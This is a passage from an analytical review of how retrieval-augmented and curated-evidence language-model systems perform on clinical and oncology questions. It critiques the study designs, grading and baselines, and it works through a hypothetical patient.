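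The grading is a weak point in the study. Experts guessed correctly 98.5% of the time whether an answer had drawn on the guideline. Their average score for the first GPT-5 system also rose from 3.80 to 4.78 in a second round. Claude's scores agreed closely with the experts', but that agreement does not validate the scores if both favored the same kind of answer. However, a preference for long answers cannot explain the gains, because retrieval cut the average answer from 484 words to 264.

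The team also gave DeepSeek the correct guideline section directly, without a search. Its score rose to 4.96 and its hallucination rate fell to zero. On this kind of question, a strong model given the right text makes almost no errors. Many of the errors that remained with retrieval occurred because the search had missed the relevant passages or ranked them too low.

A second German experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering*, Vach, Gliem and colleagues (2025) split two guidelines, one on narrowing of the carotid artery and one on acute stroke, into 770 passages and wrote 85 questions. A neuroradiologist and a neurologist, who did not know which model had produced each answer, judged whether a clinician who followed it would make an appropriate decision.

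GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, was the only one tested both with and without the guidelines. It answered 17 questions correctly without them and 49 with them. Its wrong answers fell from 28 to 13, and the rest were inaccurate but unlikely to cause harm. The context must have corrected at least 32 of the 68 answers that were not fully correct, so g was at least 47%. If it also spoiled all 17 correct answers, g would be 72%, the highest value possible. This is a very large effect, but a starting accuracy of 20% leaves a lot of room for improvement. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with the guidelines, at 60 correct answers, but the team did not test it without them, so it is unknown how much they contributed to that score.

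Vach and colleagues then traced the causes of the 50 wrong answers that the four models gave with retrieval. In 40 cases, the search did not supply the relevant information. Some passages mixed up carotid artery surgery and carotid stenting, some contained tables that the software had turned into unreadable text, and some answers were scattered across several sections. In eight cases, the model had the right passage but misused it, for example by misreading the age limit for an operation that relieves pressure on the brain. The other two errors came from badly phrased questions.

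### The right abstract, a searched abstract and an unrelated one

Both German studies used documents that were certain to contain the answer, which a clinician searching the literature can't count on. Wang and Chen tried to measure the difference this makes in *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering* (2026). They used about 8,500 questions that GPT-4o wrote from the abstracts of Cochrane reviews, which combine all the trials on a treatment by a strict method. The answer to each question was "yes", "no" or "no evidence".

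One question asked whether antiplatelet drugs reduce deaths among people with intermittent claudication, which is leg pain caused by poor circulation. GPT-4o-mini answered no, but the review had found 24% fewer deaths with the drugs than with a placebo. An error like this is easy to correct if the model receives the review, but may be hard if it receives three other articles on the subject.

The researchers compared four conditions. In the PubMed condition they excluded the original review from the search results.

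| Added context | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.3% | 67.8% |
| The abstract behind the question | 91.6% | 93.2% |
| Top three results of a PubMed search | 79.9% | 75.2% |
| A random, unrelated abstract | 58.1% | 65.1% |

When the prompt included the abstract containing the answer, the small model was nearly as accurate as the large one. This confirms that most errors came from missing knowledge rather than an inability to read the evidence. Abstracts found by search helped much less, especially for GPT-5.

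According to the methods section, the added contexts were tested on questions that the model had already answered wrongly. A note adds that the GPT-5 figures in the table were extrapolated from 500 such questions. The experiment can therefore estimate g, but it provides little information about h because the sample included no right answers that added context could turn wrong. As a result, the figures for the whole question set may be too high.

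Assuming the added context made no correct answers wrong, the table implies that the right abstract corrected 79% of each model's errors. On the same assumption, three articles from an ordinary PubMed search corrected 49% of GPT-4o-mini's errors and 23% of GPT-5's. The GPT-5 figure matches the "23% accuracy gain" in the paper's summary, although the model's accuracy in the table rises by only 7.4 percentage points. Most of GPT-5's errors were evidently correctable, but the search results were much less likely than the right abstract to correct them.

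Wang and Chen interpret the small loss with random abstracts as a sign that models cope well with irrelevant text. The sampling makes that conclusion doubtful, because accuracy cannot fall below the starting level if the test includes only questions that the model got wrong. A random abstract is also easier to dismiss than an outdated guideline on the right disease, like Passage 1 in Mrs. N.'s prompt.

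Another of their results suggests that adding literature might help most on obscure topics. Without added context, GPT-5 correctly answered 59.1% of the questions from the least-cited reviews and 79.1% of those from the most-cited ones. The age of a review made little difference. Models seem to know less about obscure evidence, which leaves more errors for retrieval to correct, provided that the search can find the few articles that exist.

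### Guidelines and cancer treatment

Cancer treatment is a harder test, because the right choice often depends on several findings at once. Two oncologists scored answers to 216 written cancer cases from three systems: a model without added text, one that retrieved from the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN, an alliance of American cancer centers), and one that used the literature. The system with the guidelines scored best on average and hallucinated least, but the scale favored it by rewarding agreement with guidelines. It still made serious errors, most often in gynecological cancers and in cancers that had spread to the brain, with nothing in its fluent prose to indicate them. In breast cancer, the worst answers usually ignored a tumor marker that should have changed the treatment.

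Literature plausibly did less well than guidelines because guideline panels have already weighed the trials against each other, whereas a model given three articles has to do this itself. However, the comparison cannot show that the sources caused the difference unless the systems were otherwise the same.

In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (August 2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues tested nine models, released between June 2025 and April 2026, on 2,005 oncology decisions. For 42.1% of the decisions, none of the models gave the correct answer. The best model on the guideline questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered 37.2% of them correctly.

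That headline figure combines two kinds of question. For 419 of them, the reference answer was the treatment that doctors had given in a published case report. Journals prefer unusual cases, so a model could be marked wrong for sensibly recommending the standard treatment. The other 1,586 questions came from NCCN guidelines, and 35.7% of those were not solved by any model. Two oncologists checked 80 of the unsolved questions, nearly all from the guidelines, and agreed that the reference answer was wrong in only two, so bad reference answers explain little of the failure.

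Zhang and colleagues apparently did not give the models the guidelines. They describe one system prompt and one question prompt, identical for all models, and no retrieval step. Their study therefore measures how well models apply guidelines from memory, and the 35.7% failure rate does not apply to systems with added context.

All nine models failed on the same 21.7% of questions that required choosing between several treatments within one part of a guideline, and on the same 77.2% of those that required recognizing that the patient belonged in another part. For example, a woman whose breast cancer has spread to her brain should move from the section on drug treatment to the one on brain metastases. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models have the clinical knowledge but lack the judgment to choose the right pathway.

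Giving the models the relevant guideline pages would have tested this. If the failures had disappeared, the models would have lacked only a memory of how the guideline was organized, whereas any that remained would have made a much stronger case for a deeper weakness. Retrieval may not easily solve such questions, because a search based on a description of breast cancer treatment is likely to return more passages about breast cancer treatment. The model would still have to recognize that it needs a different section.

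Retrieval might help more with the 348 questions where the right response was to ask for a missing test result. All nine models failed on 47.4% of these. A passage stating that the choice of drug depends on a particular gene could prompt a model to ask about that gene, but no one has tested this on this question set.

### A system compared with junior clinicians

Tung, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Large Language Models...*, compared a retrieval system with five junior clinicians on 44 fictional cases they wrote about a blood test used to screen for prostate cancer. The system drew on the European and American urology guidelines. The clinicians handled the cases first from memory and then with any reference they liked.

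The system's answers matched at least one of the guidelines in 95.5% of cases. The clinicians' answers did in 62.3% of cases when they worked from memory and 74.1% when they had references. The system ran five times on each case and gave the same recommendation in all five runs, so its 210 correct answers out of 220 amount to 42 correct cases out of 44.

This result cannot show what retrieval contributed, because the model was never tested without it. Unlike the clinicians, the system also had a calculator that estimated each patient's life expectancy from age and illnesses before any retrieval, and fixed rules that excluded patients who were unlikely to live another ten years. Those rules must have produced some of the correct answers. They also produced one of the two errors, when the calculator's estimate led them to exclude a 72-year-old man whose strong risk factors made screening appropriate.

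In the other error, a 55-year-old man had a normal result of 2.8. The retrieved European passage gave 3.0 as the usual threshold and advised repeating the test if the result was "moderately elevated". The model treated 2.8 as moderately elevated and recommended a repeat. The search had found the relevant passage, but the model did not use the threshold in it when applying the advice on repeat testing.

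The study's paired comparison is of clinicians, who scored almost 12 points higher when they could consult references and spent only five seconds longer on each case. They always worked from memory first, so a second look at the case may account for part of the gain. With 28 seconds per case, they could not read much of a 239-page document, and their score with references shows that access to a guideline does not ensure that a hurried reader will apply it correctly.

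### What the systematic reviews found

A single study's result can be favorable by chance because of the model and questions chosen, so a combined estimate would be useful. Vollmer and colleagues cite a 2025 meta-analysis by Liu, McCoy and Wright, who combined biomedical studies of retrieval and found an odds ratio of 1.35 (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.53). The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. If a model's accuracy is 60%, its odds of a correct answer are 1.5, and multiplying those odds by 1.35 corresponds to an accuracy of about 67%. A model with 90% accuracy would rise to a little over 92%.

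The estimate supports a moderate average benefit, mostly from older models, and should not be used to predict how much a new model will gain. An odds ratio above 1 implies some improvement at every starting accuracy, but under the formula above a strong model can lose accuracy, as the newest models tested by Kim and colleagues did.

Amugongo and colleagues reviewed 70 studies without pooling their results. They describe one large experiment that used five sets of multiple-choice questions. In it, retrieval from a range of medical and general sources improved the accuracy of GPT-3.5, Mixtral and GPT-4. *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Adaptation of Language Models...* (Patel, Khand and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 studies, 17 of which used retrieval alone. Its clearest example is a test of two models with and without the European guideline on acute coronary syndrome,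 the group of conditions that includes heart attacks. The table lists these results alongside those for the neurovascular guidelines, and its last column gives the lower limit for g.

| Model | Added text | Without | With | Errors corrected, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Neurovascular guidelines | 20.0% | 57.6% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | Heart guideline | 71.1% | 92.1% | 73% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Heart guideline | 78.9% | 94.7% | 75% |
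| GPT-3.5 | Broad medical sources | 60.7% | 71.6% | 28% |
| Mixtral | Broad medical sources | 61.4% | 69.5% | 21% |
| GPT-4 | Broad medical sources | 73.4% | 80.0% | 25% |

The type of source seems to matter more here than the model's starting accuracy. Adding a guideline that covers the questions corrected about half to three quarters of the errors, while adding a broad collection of sources corrected about a quarter. The models and questions differed, so the comparison is rough. It also favors guidelines, because researchers usually write such questions while consulting the guideline.

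DeepSeek R1 gained almost 16 points from retrieval in the heart guideline study. Patel and colleagues include that study in their review, yet they conclude, citing a study in radiation oncology, that models trained to reason at length, such as DeepSeek R1, gain little or nothing from retrieval. Reasoning can replace a retrieved passage when the answer follows from what the model already knows, but it cannot recover the exact recommendation of a particular committee.

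A study of a radiology chatbot shows the same contrast within a single system. With a curated reading list, the chatbot's accuracy rose from 93% to 100% in diagnosing injuries and from 48% to 87% in grading them. Diagnosis had little room for improvement, while grading depends on published scales with precise definitions, which are much easier to apply when the text is supplied than to reproduce from memory.

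Patel and colleagues also describe cases in which retrieval made answers worse. On 2,000 hospital cases, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more accurate in its best setup without retrieval than with retrieval. In a German emergency department, retrieval introduced formal errors into 23% of the answers, and physicians found a model without retrieval the most useful. On sleep medicine cases, retrieval with an ordinary search lowered a small Llama model's accuracy by 7.1%. After the developers divided the documents along their tables of contents and combined keyword search with vector search, retrieval raised accuracy by 6.1%. The text available to the model was much the same, so the way documents are divided and searched can be enough to determine whether context helps.

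The quality of this evidence is poor. Patel and colleagues judged 25 of the 35 studies at high risk of bias and only one at low risk. Most included no test at a second institution. The reviewers also list the prostate screening result among gains over models without retrieval, although that study made its comparison with clinicians. This mistake is easy to make when studies use such different baselines, but it makes the case for retrieval look stronger than it is.

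Wu (2026), in *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, examined how researchers tested these systems in 157 studies. In 140 of them, all testing was offline, with no trial in a clinical workflow. Only 47 evaluated the search separately from the answer. In the other 110, readers cannot tell whether a wrong answer arose because the search missed the evidence or because the model misused it, which are faults that need different repairs.

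The grading was also often weak. Human raters took part in 94 studies, but only 26 of those reported how well the raters agreed. Of the 41 studies that used a language model as a judge, 15 took steps to control its biases. Fewer than a third of all studies formally assessed safety. The reported gains may still be real, but a difference of a few points deserves little weight when it comes from a study with unblinded graders and a few dozen questions.

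### Specialized products and general models

Clinicians mostly use retrieval through products such as OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, which answer medical questions with references to the literature or to edited reference articles. In *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, December 2025), GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all beat these two products, which their makers present as more dependable than a general chatbot. The 1,000 test items came from two public benchmarks, MedQA, which consists of medical licensing exam questions, and HealthBench, which measures how well a model's replies match what clinicians want. The products did worst on completeness, communication, attention to context and reasoning about safety.

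The study appeared in *Nature Medicine* on June 12, 2026, with newer general models and an additional test. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that the test was added because peer reviewers objected that general models might have seen the answers to public test questions during training. The researchers collected 100 questions based on real queries from physicians. Three physicians from a panel of 12 rated each answer for correctness, completeness, clarity and safety, without knowing which system had produced it. The general models, now GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, came out ahead again.

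In the peer review file for Vishwanath's *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, at least one reviewer found "fundamental flaws" in the first version's design and conclusions, but allowed that the basic observation, that leading general models score highly on standard tests, might be correct. The 100 physician queries address part of the criticism because they were not in a public test, but they do not remove every advantage of the general models. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved in the study, told Spichak that an overall rating favors fluent, conversational answers. Ghassemi still considered the physician queries the most convincing part of the study, as did Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programs at the Shapiro Center for Research and Education.

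Both companies rejected the findings. OpenEvidence called for a retraction and alleged "a massive undisclosed conflict of interest and irredeemable methodological flaws". Its methodological complaint was mainly about the public tests, which the general models might have trained on. The alleged conflict was that the researchers had asked for access to OpenEvidence's software to build a competing product, and that the paper came after the company refused. UpToDate objected that the query sample was small, that others could not reproduce the test, and that the test had no rigorous standard for a correct answer. The researchers had published their rating criteria and some example questions, but not the full set of questions.

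Eric Oermann, the senior researcher, replied that the team stood by its results and had disclosed its interests as the journal and their institution required. He declined to comment further. The contamination complaint has merit for MedQA and HealthBench but not for the new queries. UpToDate's point about reproducibility is also fair, since outsiders cannot check 100 questions they cannot see. An undisclosed interest would justify reading the study more carefully, but it would not explain why physicians who did not know the source preferred the general models' answers.

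A later preprint found instead that OpenEvidence outperformed the general models. According to Spichak, none of its authors worked for OpenEvidence, but the company helped develop and carry out the data collection and paid the physicians who rated the answers. Spichak's description fits the comparison by Feng and colleagues. The company's role is a reason for caution, just as the alleged conflict of interest is in the other study. The results may also differ because the two studies used different questions, raters and product versions.

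Smaller comparisons do not agree either. In *AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care*, specialists at several centers, who did not know which system had produced which answer, rated ChatGPT-5 Thinking above both OpenEvidence and Prof. Valmed, a product certified in Europe as a medical device. In *Battle of the Bots*, OpenEvidence and Microsoft Copilot did best among 15 tools on 126 questions about bone and joint infections, and OpenEvidence was significantly better than five of the others. Most of the tools missed smoking as a risk factor for infection after a fracture, which the specialist guideline lists on weak evidence but with the full agreement of its experts. The tools tended to choose better-known risks such as diabetes.

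None of these head-to-head comparisons measures the effect of retrieval, because the systems differ in much more than their sources, and the leading general-purpose models can also search the web. OpenEvidence could lose even if its literature search improved its answers, because its underlying model may be weaker, and it could win even if the search contributed nothing. Measuring the effect of retrieval would require testing the same system with and without search, and outsiders cannot switch off a product's search without the company's help.

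The products also change faster than journals publish. In September 2026, OpenEvidence announced a new model, Darwin, which scored 100% on MedQA (Bruce, 2026, *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*), so the version that did worse than the general models is no longer the company's latest. The company's objection to MedQA applies to this score too, since a model that has trained on the questions can answer them from memory. A perfect score also leaves no errors for added context to correct, so the test can no longer show any benefit from retrieval for a model at this level.

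## Evidence dossiers compiled by experts or software

Most of the systems described so far give the model text written for human readers, and the model has to pick out what matters. With an evidence dossier, experts or software do part of that work beforehand. They choose and grade the sources, merge repeated reports of the same trial, and set the date through which the summary is current. The result depends on how well they do this, because a model given the whole dossier without a search step cannot retrieve what they left out.

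### The fields of a dossier

The search for Mrs. N. returned the 2023 edition of guideline G, a review article and the safety notice. A curator would replace the old edition with the 2026 one and trace the review back to trial T. Without this tracing, a model that receives a guideline, a review and a journal article reporting the same trial could treat them as three separate pieces of evidence.

The finished dossier might look like this, with figures as invented as the patient:

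| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Population | Adults with mutation M whose cancer grew during treatment with drug B; trial T excluded filtration rates below 50 |
| Intervention | Drug A, 200 milligrams daily; 100 milligrams if the filtration rate is below 45 (safety notice, 2026) |
| Comparison | Drug C |
| Outcome | Survival |
| Effect size | Median of 19 months against 14; hazard ratio 0.70 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 0.89) |
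| Certainty | Moderate for patients like those in trial T; low for patients with weak kidneys |
| Approval status | Approved for adults with mutation M after drug B |
| Date | Sources checked up to September 1, 2026 |

The hazard ratio means that, at any given time, patients on drug A were dying at 70% of the rate of patients on drug C. The oncologist can see from the certainty field that this figure comes from patients with healthier kidneys than Mrs. N.'s. The date field is easy to overlook, but it matters because a dossier finished a month before the safety notice would have recommended 200 milligrams and looked just as complete.

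Real databases have similar fields. CIViC, a public knowledge base on cancer mutations, consists of "evidence items" that curators draw from published articles. According to *CIViC MCP*, which describes a link between the database and language models, each item has a type, such as predictive or prognostic. A predictive item also records whether the mutation makes a tumor sensitive or resistant to a drug. Broader "assertions" summarize the items for one kind of cancer. The decision record that *ClinGuard* proposes also has fields for applicability and contraindications. Some tables are much wider. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026) uses one that describes 159 immunotherapy trials in 32 fields.

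Software can do some of the compiling. In *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (2026), a program sorts evidence into units linked to their sources and marks whether each source supports a treatment for the patient, limits it or leaves the question unresolved. The study did not evaluate the grading of evidence, which is arguably the hardest part of curation. Kreimeyer, Canzoniero and colleagues tested a simpler step by giving the relevant abstracts to Llama 2, an early open model. It recovered over 80% of the treatment links they had taken from OncoKB, a curated database at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center. That is a good result for such a weak model, but experts had already selected the articles.

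### Approved drugs from the Molecular Oncology Almanac

The largest gains from a dossier come from a system developed at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, whose researchers maintain the Molecular Oncology Almanac, a database that links changes in tumors to targeted drugs. *A context-augmented large language model for accurate precision oncology medicine recommendations* (Jun, Tanaka and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which retrieves entries from the almanac and gives them to a language model. The system reached up to 95% accuracy on synthetic queries and 93% on queries from practicing oncologists.

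The preprint of this work, *Implementing a context-augmented large language model to guide precision cancer medicine*, compares the model with and without added context on 234 drug-biomarker pairs. A biomarker is a measurable feature of the tumor, here usually a mutation.

| Added context | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 54–69% |
| Unstructured database | 73–85% |
| Structured database | 91–99% |

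The team presumably reports ranges because it counted both exact and partial matches. Comparing the low ends and the high ends separately implies that the structured entries corrected at least 80% to 97% of the model's errors. The clinical guidelines in the previous section corrected at least half to three quarters.

Structuring the database also improved the results. Precision, the share of suggested drugs that were right, was 49.0% with the unstructured database and 79.9% with the structured one, so about one in five suggestions was still wrong. The share of correct drugs that the model found rose from about 65% to 89%, calculated from the preprint's precision and F1, a measure that combines the two. If both databases held the same facts, the layout alone produced the improvement. A likely reason is that a paragraph about one drug often mentions other drugs and mutations, whereas a table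 row keeps them apart.

The size of the benefit is uncertain because the institute has published two widely different baselines. Dougherty reports in *Dana-Farber Researchers Create Experimental AI-based Oncologist's Assistant*, an account from the institute's communications office, that GPT-4o scored 85.9% to 89.3% without the almanac, depending on prompt complexity. Against that baseline, 95% is a gain of 6 to 9 points, whereas the preprint implies a gain of 30 or more. Better prompts or more lenient scoring could explain the difference between the baselines. Even the smaller gain would mean that the entries corrected at least half of the errors.

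The task was to find approved therapies, which is much narrower than choosing the best treatment. If drugs A and C were both approved for mutation M, a system that listed both would get full marks, but Mrs. N.'s oncologist would still have to choose between them and work out the dose. The almanac's own matching software, which uses no language model, gives some idea of how much the two tasks differ. In a cohort from a precision oncology trial, the software nominated a median of two therapies per patient and identified the strategy doctors used in 47% of cases, according to Dana-Farber.

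The errors on the oncologists' roughly 100 queries followed a pattern. When no approved drug existed for a patient, the model sometimes invented one. Dougherty reports that after Jun made the output less "creative", the model gave the answer that no approved option had been found. An empty dossier seems to be hard for a language model to handle because the dossier contains nothing correct to restate. The developers offer the system for research only and want a clinical trial before anyone uses it in care.

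### Two systems for tumor boards

A molecular tumor board is a panel of specialists that recommends cancer treatment based on a tumor's genetic findings. Its members consider approved drugs, early trials and sometimes laboratory results, so a list of approvals covers only part of the evidence they use.

*Expert-Guided Large Language Models for Clinical Decision Support in Precision Oncology* (Lammert, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) describes MEREDITH, a system for molecular tumor boards built on Google's Gemini Pro. The first version retrieved only literature listed in PubMed. After feedback from a board at a large German cancer center, the team added studies of drug response in the specific tumor type, trial databases, drug approvals and guidelines. They tested both versions on 10 fictional patients for whom the board had compiled its own recommendations.

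The average cosine similarity between the system's suggestions and the board's rose from 0.71 to 0.76, but two recommendations that name different drugs for the same mutation could still score highly on this measure. Lammert and colleagues also report 94.7% concordance between the improved system and the experts. However, the system proposed a median of four options per patient and the board two, and a longer list is more likely to include the board's choices. Some of the extra options were based on preclinical data from cells or animals.

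The improvement is plausible because the added sources are the ones a board consults. But the same board advised the developers, wrote the reference answers and judged the relevance of the output, all on the same 10 cases. A fair test would need new patients and a different board.

Berman, Sundberg Malek and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval Augmented Therapy Suggestion for Molecular Tumor Boards*, used real cases from the board at Tübingen University Hospital and searched only PubMed. They used the smallest version of Llama 2, which the hospital could run on its own computers. For each patient, the system searched for the cancer type plus a mutated gene, then prompted the model for the best treatment with references. The system used OncoKB only to decide which genes to look up, and the prompt did not include the treatments that OncoKB lists for those genes.

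The results were poor. About 17% of the references in the 40 answers were inventions. Only a quarter of the answers mentioned the treatment that the board had recommended. Board members then labeled a set of answers and the real articles cited in them, and a clinician rewrote the queries for a second round:

| Judgment by board members | Automatic queries | Clinician's queries |
|---|---|---|
| Cited articles irrelevant to the case | 87% | 68% |
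| Answer makes no sense for the patient | 53% | 38% |
| Answer is a plausible alternative | 16% | 38% |
| Answer matches the board | 32% | 25% |

These percentages seem to come from only 19 answers in the first round and perhaps as few as eight in the second, so the fall in matching answers may be due to chance. The high share of irrelevant articles is harder to dismiss, and is similar to the 78% that Kim and colleagues found in their much larger study. A better query helped, but two thirds of the cited articles were still irrelevant.

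MEREDITH's wider sources may not explain its better results, because the two systems also differ in almost everything else. MEREDITH used a stronger model, Gemini Pro, and was tested on 10 fictional cases from a German board whose feedback shaped the system. Its draft version, like the other system, searched only PubMed and scored 0.71, compared with 0.76 for the final version. This suggests that the added sources explain only a small part of the difference between the two systems.

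### Agents that gather their own evidence

Newer models can search for evidence themselves, and several can divide the work. If they did this reliably, hospitals might not need curators. *Agentic systems for breast cancer treatment recommendations* (de Almeida, Borges and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on 72 real patients from a private clinic in Curitiba, Brazil, 18 at each of the four stages of the disease.

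Gemini 3.5 Flash, which had access to the clinic doctors' decisions, wrote 1,147 scoring criteria for the cases. Answers gained points for desirable content and lost points for harmful or unsuitable content, and a score of 1 meant an answer had earned every available point. The models being tested received only the case summary and, in some versions, search tools. In the most complex version, the model created its own helpers, each with search tools, and a separate fact checker revised the result.

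The researchers published scores for four types of criteria, covering drugs, surgery, radiotherapy and further tests. Adding these together gives the following totals:

| Model | No tools | Web search | PubMed search | Team with fact checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.527 | 0.569 | 0.564 | 0.577 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.524 | 0.570 | 0.548 | 0.581 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.492 | 0.495 | 0.501 | 0.513 |
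| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.405 | 0.393 | 0.362 | 0.431 |

Claude Opus 4.8 with a team had the highest score, 0.594. The differences are modest, given that score's uncertainty of about ±0.025. Still, the weakest model got worse when it could search PubMed, while GPT-5.5 improved. In the German guideline study by Vollmer and colleagues, weaker models gained the most, but a search program chose the passages for them. A weak model may therefore benefit from good text and still be bad at finding it.

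An oncologist checked every claim in 10 answers from Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of the best performers, and found 75 errors. These included 15 wrong recommendations, 12 missing ones and 17 correct ones with a wrong justification. There were also 12 citations to real sources that did not support the claim, two invented references and four outdated claims, even though the system could search the web and had a fact checker.

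Checking took 15 hours and 45 minutes, or about an hour and a half per patient. This may be the best practical argument for curated dossiers. If a hospital's experts spend an hour and a half verifying one entry on drug A, every later patient with mutation M benefits, whereas evidence that agents assemble anew for each patient has to be checked every time.

### What curation removes and what it brings in

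Curation should reduce the number of irrelevant passages, and supplying the right entry can have a large effect. In *From Mutation to Medication*, Ashrafi and Daneshjou (2026) asked models about drugs to which the patient's tumor was resistant, according to CIViC. Without the relevant CIViC entry in the prompt, seven commercial models strongly recommended such a drug in 4.5% to 22.8% of 312 cases. With it, the rate fell to between 0.3% and 3.5%. Because the prompt contained the same entry used for scoring, this improvement is an upper limit on what search could achieve.

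Ordinary searches of a curated database can give much worse results. *OpenMTB-Audit* (Ashrafi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurately models judged proposed treatments for 500 invented patients with lung cancer as supported, partially supported, unsupported or impossible to judge from the information given. Adding the top five records from the CIViC database lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 67.6% to 60.8% and the smaller GPT-4o-mini's from 69.4% to 52.4%.

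In the published breakdown, GPT-4o-mini became slightly better at rejecting the wrong drugs, but the share of sound recommendations it accepted fell from roughly 80% to 40%. It may have treated a drug's absence from the five records as a sign that no evidence supported the drug. So even with a good source, the search still has to find the right records unless the model receives the whole dossier.

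Gaps in the database itself can also reduce accuracy. Ashrafi and colleagues also built a program that applies fixed rules to the evidence, without a language model, and removed five mutation profiles from its records. Its accuracy was 47.9% on the 165 affected cases, compared with 91.2% on the full set with complete records. However, it mostly answered that it had too little information to judge, which a clinician can act on, whereas the almanac system sometimes filled a gap with an invented drug.

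Curators also disagree about what belongs in a dossier. Ashrafi and Daneshjou looked up CIViC's 312 resistance entries in OncoKB, which contained assessments of 175 but confirmed resistance in only 41. The other 134 are not necessarily mistakes, since many CIViC entries rest on single case reports or laboratory work, and OncoKB's curators may require stronger evidence. But a model that searches CIViC will warn against drugs it would allow if it searched OncoKB instead.

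Condensing an entry can also remove a condition that changes its meaning. Olaparib is a drug for cancers with a BRCA1 mutation. The almanac contains the correct statement that "secondary mutations in BRCA1 may confer resistance" to drugs of this class. A program that extracts only the gene, the drug and the word "resistance" will wrongly classify olaparib as ineffective for the patients it is meant to treat. After Ashrafi and Daneshjou discarded entries with such conditions and entries that named no specific mutation, the number of resistance cases from the almanac fell from 88 to 20.

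The almanac also has to be kept up to date. Its change log, vanallenlab's *Releases* (2024), lists 10 updates in 2024. Most of the changes add or revise approvals, but the February release removed one because the FDA had narrowed its approval of erdafitinib for urinary tract cancers to exclude changes in the gene FGFR2. A January copy of the almanac would still have listed the drug as approved for patients with those changes. The log also records ordinary mistakes, including a citation with a missing digit that pointed to the wrong article and an approval dated almost five years too late.

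OncoKB changes at a similar pace. *Data Release v6.1* (2026) reports that its curators added 25 treatments for specific biomarkers in 2025, or about one every two weeks. Evidence levels also change. *Data Release v5.4* (2025) raised one breast cancer mutation from the second-highest level to the highest after the FDA approved a drug for it. A hospital that compiled its own dossiers would have to track these changes or pay someone else to do so.

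The case for curation is strong for common decisions that depend on a few well-defined facts, such as which drugs are approved for a mutation. It is weaker for rare combinations of findings, because no one may have written an entry for them. Dukes, Yost and colleagues (2026), in *Guideline-anchored retrieval-augmented generation outperforms baseline and literature-only configurations in gynecologic oncology*, found an advantage for guidelines over a literature search, but their systems also ran on different models. A cleaner experiment would test one model separately with a current dossier, a year-old version of that dossier, and an ordinary search, and compare the errors.

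### Agreement with a tumor board

Several of these studies score a system by its agreement with a tumor board or with the treating doctors. This standard is unreliable because another board might have decided differently, though it seems a natural choice when a patient's case falls outside the guidelines and has no established correct answer.

The best evidence on how often experts agree comes from individual specialists, not whole boards. Ashrafi and colleagues asked two oncologists with tumor board experience to judge 50 of the study's lung cancer cases independently. They gave the same verdict on 34, and their chance-corrected agreement was moderate, at 0.55. One oncologist matched the official answers in all 50 cases. A system that copied this oncologist exactly would therefore score 100% against the official answers and 68% against the other oncologist's verdicts.

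The two oncologists agreed on nearly all the clearly unsupported treatments. In seven cases they disagreed about whether the file contained enough information to decide. In three others, they disagreed about whether crizotinib, an approved drug for a rare mutation, deserved full support when better options might exist. The researchers had deliberately included many cases on which AI systems disagreed, so the oncologists would probably agree more often in routine practice, although tumor boards tend to see the difficult cases.

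Boards also have information that the model is not given. One Tübingen patient had cancer at the junction of the esophagus and stomach, with extra copies of the ERBB2 gene. The board chose trastuzumab deruxtecan based on a laboratory score for the tumor and the patient's earlier treatment with trastuzumab, a related drug. The query contained neither fact. Counting a different answer as an error would penalize the model for not using information it never received, and a matching answer would have been partly luck.

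Local circumstances also influence the reference. In the Brazilian study, the criteria came from decisions made at one private clinic, which must have depended partly on the available drugs and the habits of a few doctors. An answer that followed a newer guideline could lose points under those criteria.

Researchers could make agreement more informative by giving the same file to several boards and to the system. If the boards agreed with each other on 70% of cases and with the system on 68%, the system would be performing about as well as another board. If the boards agreed with each other on 95% of cases, the same 68% would be a serious concern. The test would measure how closely the system matches current expert opinion, and researchers would still have to follow patients to learn whether the recommended treatments helped them.

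## Trial eligibility information

A trial's eligibility criteria determine who can join, and later help doctors judge whether the results apply to their patients. Most experiments with language models concern recruitment, but applicability matters whenever a model bases a recommendation on a trial.

A trial's results can apply to patients who are not eligible for it, because patients must meet every criterion to join, including practical ones. Someone who lives too far away for weekly visits cannot take part, but the result applies to them as well as it does to participants. A patient can also meet every criterion and still be 20 years older than most participants, so the result may apply less well to them.

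### Applying trial T's result to Mrs. N.

Suppose trial T has finished with the result given in the dossier. The trial admitted nobody with a kidney filtration rate below 50. Mrs. N.'s rate is 40, so the result includes no patients with kidney function as low as hers.

The result may still hold for her because her tumor has mutation M and halving the dose should stop the drug from building up in her blood. But this is an inference from how the drug works, and the trial did not test it.

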